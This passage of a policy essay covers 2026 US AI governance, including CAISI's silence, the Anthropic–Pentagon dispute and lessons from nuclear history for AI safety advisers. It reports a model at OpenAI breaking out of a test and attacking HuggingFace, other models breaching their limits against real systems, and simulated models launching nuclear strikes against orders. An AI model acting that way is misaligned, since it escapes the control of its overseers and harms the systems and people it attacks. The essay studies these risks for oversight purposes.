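On 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked two White House officials to let CAISI resume publishing its research (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He based his argument on competition with China. In his letter, he credited the center with showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones and with publishing research on security vulnerabilities (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). OpenAI also asked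 policymakers to give the center more money and support. The center was still not publishing in November.

There can be good reasons to keep some test results private, since a detailed account of how a model helps someone break into a computer network could also help attackers. But the center could still publish its conclusions without those details, as it had done before. Its researchers can now warn officials about a model, but people outside government can't find out whether they have.

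### Answering to the White House

The center's ties to the White House grew closer during the year. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: science office director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior staff to the White House to report to the same two men. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes both details to the news site The Information.

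On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who wanted to protect current staff. Critics told the AP that political appointees might change or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to Trump could bring the center more prominence, and perhaps more money.

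The second view deserves serious consideration, because a center with $10 million and an acting director is easy to ignore, and a finding about a dangerous model is more useful if someone can take it to the president that day. A larger budget would be some evidence that the arrangement was working. The critics' fear is harder to test. If the White House softened a report, only the staff would know, because the center no longer publishes anything outsiders could compare with official statements.

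Britain's AI Security Institute, which also began as an AI Safety Institute in 2023, has about eight times CAISSI's budget. It too is part of a government department and depends on companies for access to their models, but it shows that a testing body can answer to ministers and still publish. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites the institute's 4 August report on a security incident. The paper lists that incident with several others that summer in which models broke through the boundaries set for them and acted against real systems.

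### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff who wanted to put more weight on safety, entered classified work early. Its Claude became the first frontier model (one of the most capable available) inside highly restricted government networks, through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

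Anthropic's terms did not allow the military to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. In early 2026 Pentagon leaders demanded that the military be free to use commercial models for "all lawful use cases". Anthropic refused. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, reports that the company objected specifically to mass surveillance of Americans and to weapons that attack targets without human intervention.

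After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. The government normally uses this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued over the designation, which bars the Pentagon from using Claude and contractors from using it in their defense work.

The Pentagon argues that a private supplier should not decide what the armed forces may do, because elected leaders answer to voters for military decisions and company executives don't. A limit discovered in the middle of an operation also causes practical problems. Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users because of restrictions Anthropic builds into the model. The Pentagon and Anthropic had also argued over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation already under way.

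The case for Anthropic starts with the Pentagon's choice of a label that affected other companies' work, when it could have ended the contract and bought from a rival. Seventeen former senior officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and two former national security advisers, argued Anthropic's side in a brief on 20 October. They called the security finding a pretext, noting that the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before taking any formal steps. They thought the penalty was retaliation for Anthropic's public positions and its refusal, and a warning to every other contractor not to do the same.

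Anthropic's rivals were more accommodating. xAI accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work in February. OpenAI, which announced its agreement just after the break with Anthropic, also accepted use for all lawful purposes. But it said that its contract protected limits much like Anthropic's, and that its own cleared engineers and safety researchers would stay involved. If those protections work as described, OpenAI kept its access and got most of what Anthropic was asking for. Outsiders can't easily check this because the work is classified.

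#### The two court rulings

Anthropic fought the government in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for the company and found the Pentagon's actions troubling and retaliatory. On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation 2 to 1.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the majority's reasoning. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for considering Claude a security risk in its systems, whether the Pentagon or a contractor had put the model there. They said the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it thought essential, not because the company supported more regulation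 of AI. They also held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. They wrote that balancing the risks was a job for the president and the secretary.

This reasoning gives officials wide discretion. On the majority's view, a safety restriction can itself be the security risk if it might stop the product from doing what the military wants. A supplier that openly states its limits could then be in more danger than one that says nothing about them. But the Pentagon needs to know that software will work in an emergency, and judges are poorly placed to second-guess its assessment of that.

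The D.C. Circuit's decision matters more than the California one on this question. The former officials' brief explains that Congress gave that court exclusive authority over such designations, so the ruling applies nationwide. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast, and the court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case when Morse wrote on 20 November.

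Within a few months of the dispute, some members of Congress had introduced three bills that would turn Anthropic's restrictions into federal rules. In July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a narrower measure, a ban on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Meanwhile other departments kept dealing with Anthropic. Amazon took safety concerns about the company's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom a source in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) called "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's new models because it worried they could carry out cyberattacks. It thus wanted more restrictions on the newest models after Hegseth's department had punished the company for restricting its models too much.

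### The June memorandum and the new AI czar

The Pentagon had already said in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means getting an AI system to do what its makers and users intend. In June Trump signed a national security memorandum ordering the Pentagon to get the most advanced models to soldiers and intelligence analysts faster, and to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons. The rewrite matters to the argument over lawful use because a company that accepts any lawful use leaves the limits to Congress and to policies the Pentagon can change.

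The memorandum also required the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Researchers at those companies may therefore get more access to intelligence officials, but they will have it as employees and could lose it if their employer loses its standing with the government, as Anthropic quickly did.

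On 4 October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of White House AI policy. Clayton also leads the new "Super Intelligence Force", which is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others (NPR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). He was previously a federal prosecutor and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The White House job covers domestic technology and economic policy as well (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026).

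Clayton isn't an AI specialist, so he will need advisers. As a spy chief, he can take their warnings directly to the president, but he comes from agencies that do most of their work in secret. The White House has also commissioned a report on AI risks from its council of outside science advisers. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but by November his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

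### What security officials think about losing control of AI

A survey published in September suggests that many people in national security share the researchers' worries. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran it with support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The think tank invited 350 people, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July. Of these, 87 percent were current or former US government employees, typically with about ten years of service. They included former under secretaries and retired generals.

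| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How likely is it that AI will operate outside human control within ten years? | The median was 33%, and the middle half of answers lay between 15% and 75%. 87% of respondents said at least 10%. |
| How likely is an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% said at least 10%. |
| How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction within 50 years? | A majority said less than 1%. |
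| Would reliable warning signs come before AI that matches people in all fields? | 39% were confident and 39% were skeptical. |
| Could operators detect an AI agent that exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behavior? | 48% said it depended entirely on implementation, and 26% thought it difficult or impossible. |

These figures show that dozens of experienced officials take the danger seriously, but we can't infer from them what the average security official thinks. The organizers found respondents through their own professional networks and other respondents' suggestions. Tkeshelashvili and her colleagues acknowledge that people who already cared about AI risk may have been more likely to take part.

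The respondents' answers are also hard to reconcile. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), describes loss of control as a situation with no way to regain control. Someone who gives that a one-in-three chance within ten years would normally put the chance of a catastrophe fairly high too, yet most respondents put it below 10 percent. Some may have pictured a gradual handover of decisions to machines, and others a sudden takeover. The press release also says that 33 percent of respondents expected the scenario, but 33 percent was the median probability they gave it.

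The survey's headline finding, that 61 percent put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept, is based on only the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions. But the survey closed before the summer's incidents became public, and the lead author thinks the incidents would have affected the results.

The respondents gave Anthropic's position some support. When asked which uses of AI should be off limits, 56 percent chose lethal weapons that act without human authorization and 52 percent chose mass surveillance. Far more, 96 percent, wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Nearly half the security specialists in the survey did not consider mass surveillance off limits, so the Pentagon's view was not unusual.

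The respondents were more worried about the government's lack of expertise. The Pentagon had once asked JASON for a report on AI, but respondents said officials now depended on the companies for information about what the models could do. One complained of "no independent capacity for evaluation", and another said the policy community could not tell hype from technical reality. Some feared that companies would use this dependence to shape policy for profit. Several wanted the government to pay for more research on where AI fails in security work, so that agencies could check the companies' claims.

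## Which lessons carry over to AI?

In 2025 Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language writing that paired AI with nuclear terms such as "arms control", then followed up the reference lists. She included only works that were mainly about AI's risks or governance and explicitly drew on nuclear history or theory. She left out general discussions of the AI-nuclear comparison and works that made no recommendations.

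The 43 works fall into four groups, covering the early years of a powerful technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful even if the two are not closely similar, though critics often say they differ too much for the comparison to help. Ideas such as deterrence help people describe competition over AI precisely, including how it differs from the Cold War. Finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself. Bold proposals also sound less absurd once people know that the United States formally offered to put its bombs under international control.

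Hatz's second point is the most convincing. Her third could help or harm, because nuclear history can also make a crash program look respectable. She selected works that set out to draw lessons, so her review is better evidence of how people use the comparison than of whether it improves their conclusions. None of her four groups covers advisers, so the differences need to be worked through separately for them.

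### Differences that matter to an adviser

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. This gives AI researchers some bargaining power that Oppenheimer lacked. When he lost his clearance he could no longer work on weapons, whereas an AI researcher who falls out with the Pentagon can keep building AI. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), an opinion piece in Common Dreams, concludes from the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence. That is more plausible for AI researchers than for the atomic scientists, because rival companies compete to hire them. But much of the bargaining power belongs to their employers, and officials have good reason to discount advice about AI from someone whose company sells it.

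Private ownership also changes whom an adviser needs to persuade. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of AI companies, who can each decide to release a model, with a president who can order a nuclear launch alone. A safety researcher may sometimes achieve more by persuading a chief executive than by persuading a general.

AI's many civilian uses make it easier for researchers to stay independent, since they can earn a living without defense money. But those uses also make an adviser's recommendations harder to adopt. A nuclear power program doesn't need bomb-grade uranium, so governments can restrict the material without closing power stations. Klyman and Piliero find no such line between civilian and weapons uses in AI, where a system that helps chemists design drugs might also help someone make a nerve agent. Paying customers would object to restrictions on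 a system they find useful.

Disagreement about the danger weakens advisers badly. In 1949 both sides of the hydrogen bomb debate knew roughly what the weapon would do to a city. AI experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, so an official who dislikes a warning can find a qualified person to contradict it. Participants in a February 2026 roundtable called the catastrophic risks of nuclear weapons certain and those of AI uncertain and changing (Federation of American Scientists, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks*, 2026). In a background paper for the roundtable, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that AI might never have a "Hiroshima moment". If he is right, no single event will settle the disagreement about AI's danger.

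AI has no equivalent to Restricted Data, so outsiders can test many of the models that officials worry about and publish what they find. This may not last. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls the Atomic Energy Act "a ready precedent" for letting agencies classify AI research, even research done outside government, though such a scheme would have to satisfy the law. In his August 2026 essay *Locked Down*, Leicht expects the government's decisions about which models need review to be secret. He warns that intelligence agencies will then argue that only they know enough to judge.

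Unlike a bomb in storage, an AI system can act on its own. Leicht reports that a model inside OpenAI broke out of a test without instructions and attacked another AI company, HuggingFace. When the system itself is the hazard, an adviser has a better answer to officials who care mainly about staying ahead, because owning the system first does not protect the owner from it. Teller's case for the Super, by contrast, assumed that the weapon would be safe in American hands.

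An AI safety adviser still has to prove that the hazard exists. Sandia's engineers could burn a circuit board and show people the result, but Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that there is not yet a method all experts would accept for detecting harmful behavior in an AI system beforehand.

AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons did. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that the country's defenses are not prepared to adapt as quickly as they will need to. Officials will therefore keep needing fresh advice, but anyone who leaves an AI company for a government post soon starts to fall behind. On balance, this favors people who divide their time between research and advice over full-time insiders. Bob Peurifoy took sixteen years to get one dangerous weapon off alert, and AI advisers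 can't count on having that long to fix a problem.

### Check that the race is real

The physicists had good reason to fear a German bomb in 1939, but their government did not learn until late in the war that Germany had given up trying to build one. Americans made a similar mistake after Sputnik. Intelligence estimates predicted hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles by about 1960, and analysts at RAND worked long hours on how to survive the "missile gap". According to Daniel Ellsberg, one of those analysts, a new estimate in 1961 put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty. Ellsberg's security clearances had not helped him avoid the error, because the mistaken estimates were themselves secret.

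China is now the rival in the race, as Germany and the Soviet Union were then. Gibbons quotes a 2024 recommendation to Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the current race "Manhattan Project 2".

The obvious objection is that China's AI capabilities are visible. The leading openly available models are Chinese, as Leicht notes, so anyone can download and test them. Officials can also underestimate a rival, as Groves did when he expected the Soviet bomb to take up to twenty years.

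The lesson still holds if the adviser asks a narrow enough question. Chinese companies are certainly competing, but that doesn't show that China is rushing to build the particular system that an American agency wants to excuse from a safety test. Hatz finds that scholars mostly reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, but accept that one could develop in military uses. An adviser can ask what evidence would show that the rival is not racing, and who is looking for it.

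Even a real lead in AI may give the leader little extra time. Soviet spies got so much out of Los Alamos that Ord expects the leader's main ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind. He therefore advises against putting off safety work until just before powerful AI arrives.

### Agree on terms before entering

James Franck joined the bomb project on the condition that he would get a hearing at the highest level. That condition helped get his report to Stimson's office, where it had no visible effect. Joseph Rotblat apparently had no agreement about leaving, and when he left he had to keep his reasons to himself.

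Anthropic tried to set terms as a supplier, while OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to loosen their safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems, according to Scientific American. The dispute that followed supports the best objection to this lesson, that the stronger party can reopen the terms and go to a competitor if it doesn't get its way. A company also chooses its terms partly for business reasons. The Berkman Klein Center's *Don’t bet that the Pentagon* (2026) summarizes an article by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, who think Anthropic's refusal helped it pose as the moral supplier. They advise the public not to count on either side.

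Individuals should still set terms, but only terms they can carry out alone. Franck could not make Stimson read anything. A researcher who has written permission to resign and explain why, without revealing secrets, can use it whether or not officials cooperate. The lesson is weaker for companies. A legal limit on weapons or surveillance will last longer than one a company sets, because no supplier can win a contract by dropping it.

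### Keep an income and a public voice outside

Richard Garwin could testify against Nixon's airliner partly because IBM paid his salary. The nearest equivalent in AI is a small group of outside organizations that test models. After the HuggingFace attack, two of them, METR and Redwood Research, set out to find what had gone wrong at OpenAI. Leicht says such groups have more expertise than anyone else outside the AI developers. He hopes they can stay better at testing than the National Security Agency, because that would make it harder for the government to move all oversight into secret agencies.

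But these groups need the companies' permission to examine unreleased models, much as JASON depended on its sponsors. Speaking in public can also end an adviser's access, as PSAC's members found in 1973.

This lesson carries over best of the six. An outsider who questions official claims about AI has far more evidence than a physicist without a clearance had in 1950. Zaidi and Dafoe also conclude from the early nuclear years that the public sphere may be an important source of influence. The weak point is access to the models, which Congress could fix by requiring companies to let independent testers examine them. Leicht favors the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would give such testers a formal role.

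### Expect a clearance or contract to be used as leverage

Oppenheimer lost his clearance after giving advice that powerful people disliked, and Anthropic lost its defense business after refusing a contract term. The government can also apply pressure without a formal penalty. Leicht describes how the administration stopped Anthropic from giving more customers access to a restricted system and told OpenAI to delay a family of models. No law required the companies to comply, but they feared something worse if they refused.

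A government can use a warning about AI as leverage against those who gave it. Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) points out that Anthropic had helped to argue that frontier AI was powerful enough to need controls like those on nuclear weapons. The government then used the same logic to argue that such a technology should not be left to a private company.

One objection is that AI companies also have leverage over the government. Leicht thinks the government needs the leading companies for its strategic position and for the stock market, so it can't punish all of them. Another objection is that researchers who always expect retaliation may start censoring themselves, which would give officials the silence they wanted without threats.

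Such self-censorship is James Thomson's effectiveness trap again. Researchers can avoid it by settling beforehand which decisions would justify losing access, and the lesson is sound if they apply it this way. It also gives a research group a reason not to take most of its money from one agency, since a group that can't afford to lose a contract has little freedom to invoke the terms it negotiated.

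### Prefer safety measures the institution also wants

Permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, succeeded quickly because they gave Kennedy more control over his own nuclear weapons. Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, has called for a "permissive action link for AI", meaning a safety technology that the United States would want its competitors to use too. Klyman and Piliero quote him approvingly.

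Some people in the security world want this. The think tank CNAS (2026) treats alignment as a national security problem, although it also considers the urgency of recent US policy appropriate. Nearly half the respondents to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had worked in the Defense Department, and respondents were almost unanimous about human control of nuclear weapons. Panda suggests screening people who operate sensitive AI systems for reliability, another measure that officers would recognize because the military already does this for people who handle nuclear weapons.

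But a more dependable system is also more useful for harmful purposes. An AI that always follows orders would suit a government that wanted to spy on its citizens. Safety work can also speed up deployment. Hatz describes Stafford and colleagues' model of technology races, in which investing in safety sometimes increases total risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. The coded locks may have had a similar effect in Europe.

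This lesson is useful for predicting which measures officials will adopt soon, but it is a poor way to judge which matter most. An adviser who followed it strictly would have supported the locks but would not have pushed to take the SRAM-A missiles off alert.

### Keep contact with the other side's scientists

The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* contrasts the failed appeals of 1945 with the later work of Soviet and American physicists, whose contacts had led to American seismographs being installed near the main Soviet test site by the 1980s. Chinese and Western AI researchers now hold similar dialogues, and in September 2026 the Chinese and American governments agreed to talk about an AI hotline (Kahn, 2026, *Beijing and Washington agree to talk about an AI hotline*).

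Nuclear scientists had something physical to measure. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz explain that the inspectors did this by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Inspectors have no comparable way to tell a permitted AI model from a banned one.

According to Hatz, Baker argues that verifying AI treaties might be no harder than verifying nuclear ones if inspectors concentrate on computer chips. Klyman and Piliero suggest regulating behavior instead, modeled on the US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, under which each navy warns the other of dangerous maneuvers. China and the United States could similarly notify each other of AI accidents or of plans to train very large models.

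Foreign contacts are worth keeping because they take little effort to maintain and years to become useful. But they conflict with access to one's own government, since someone with a clearance has to account for foreign contacts and may come under suspicion for them. AI researchers will probably have to have some people maintain the contacts and others keep the access, as Pugwash did.

### Should safety researchers seek access?

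Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control. Both work at the Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, so they are recommending a course they have taken themselves. They argue that diplomats and officers are not ready for the ways AI might behave in a crisis. In one experiment they cite, five language models made decisions for imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. In a later study of twelve models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders. Those models are now out of date, and simulations are weak evidence of how models would behave in a real command post. But the armed forces are adopting newer models, and competent people need to test them for the same faults.

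Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable said that officials didn't know the models well enough to write precise rules, and that developers didn't know enough about nuclear operations to foresee how their models would behave there. Researchers can't learn such things from published papers, so this is a strong argument for giving them access, though not for giving all of them government jobs. The Federation proposed regular dialogues, joint testing and incident reporting, and part-time advisers could do much of that.

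In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West fear that safety researchers are helping to lower the standards for military AI. They start with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later pioneered technological risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a danger and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

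No public body has set such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies and safety organizations have filled the gap with looser standards of their own and justified them by a supposed race with China. They also accuse AI researchers of borrowing engineering terms such as "safety case" and weakening their meaning. An official who hears that a model has a safety case might believe it has passed the sort of scrutiny a reactor gets.

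The critics seem to have been right to worry about standards, since the Pentagon said in January 2026 that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment." Their doubts about AI's abilities look weaker now that models have broken into real computer systems. They also grouped many safety researchers with the people promoting military AI. The nuclear record gives a reason to separate the two groups, because Carl Walske set strict accident standards from inside the Pentagon. If researchers who would insist on such standards stay away, officials will hear mostly from suppliers.

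Other critics object to the nuclear comparison itself. Gibbons argues that talk of a new Manhattan Project is misdirecting policy when the government needs time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI. Several people at the roundtable added that such talk obscures the fact that private companies are building the technology, and that the government can't manage their work through central secrecy and direct control. Hatz answers that policymakers already use the comparison, so scholars should keep examining it critically.

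Safety researchers should take Gibbons's point seriously, because they can't control what an official concludes from a frightening comparison. In 1950, after a warning that the Super might become a weapon of genocide, Truman by the usual account asked whether the Russians could build one. Researchers can reduce this risk by comparing AI with particular nuclear episodes instead of with the bomb as a whole. The Goldsboro crash, for example, gives an official no reason to race anyone, because its lesson is about trusting a switch that had failed elsewhere.
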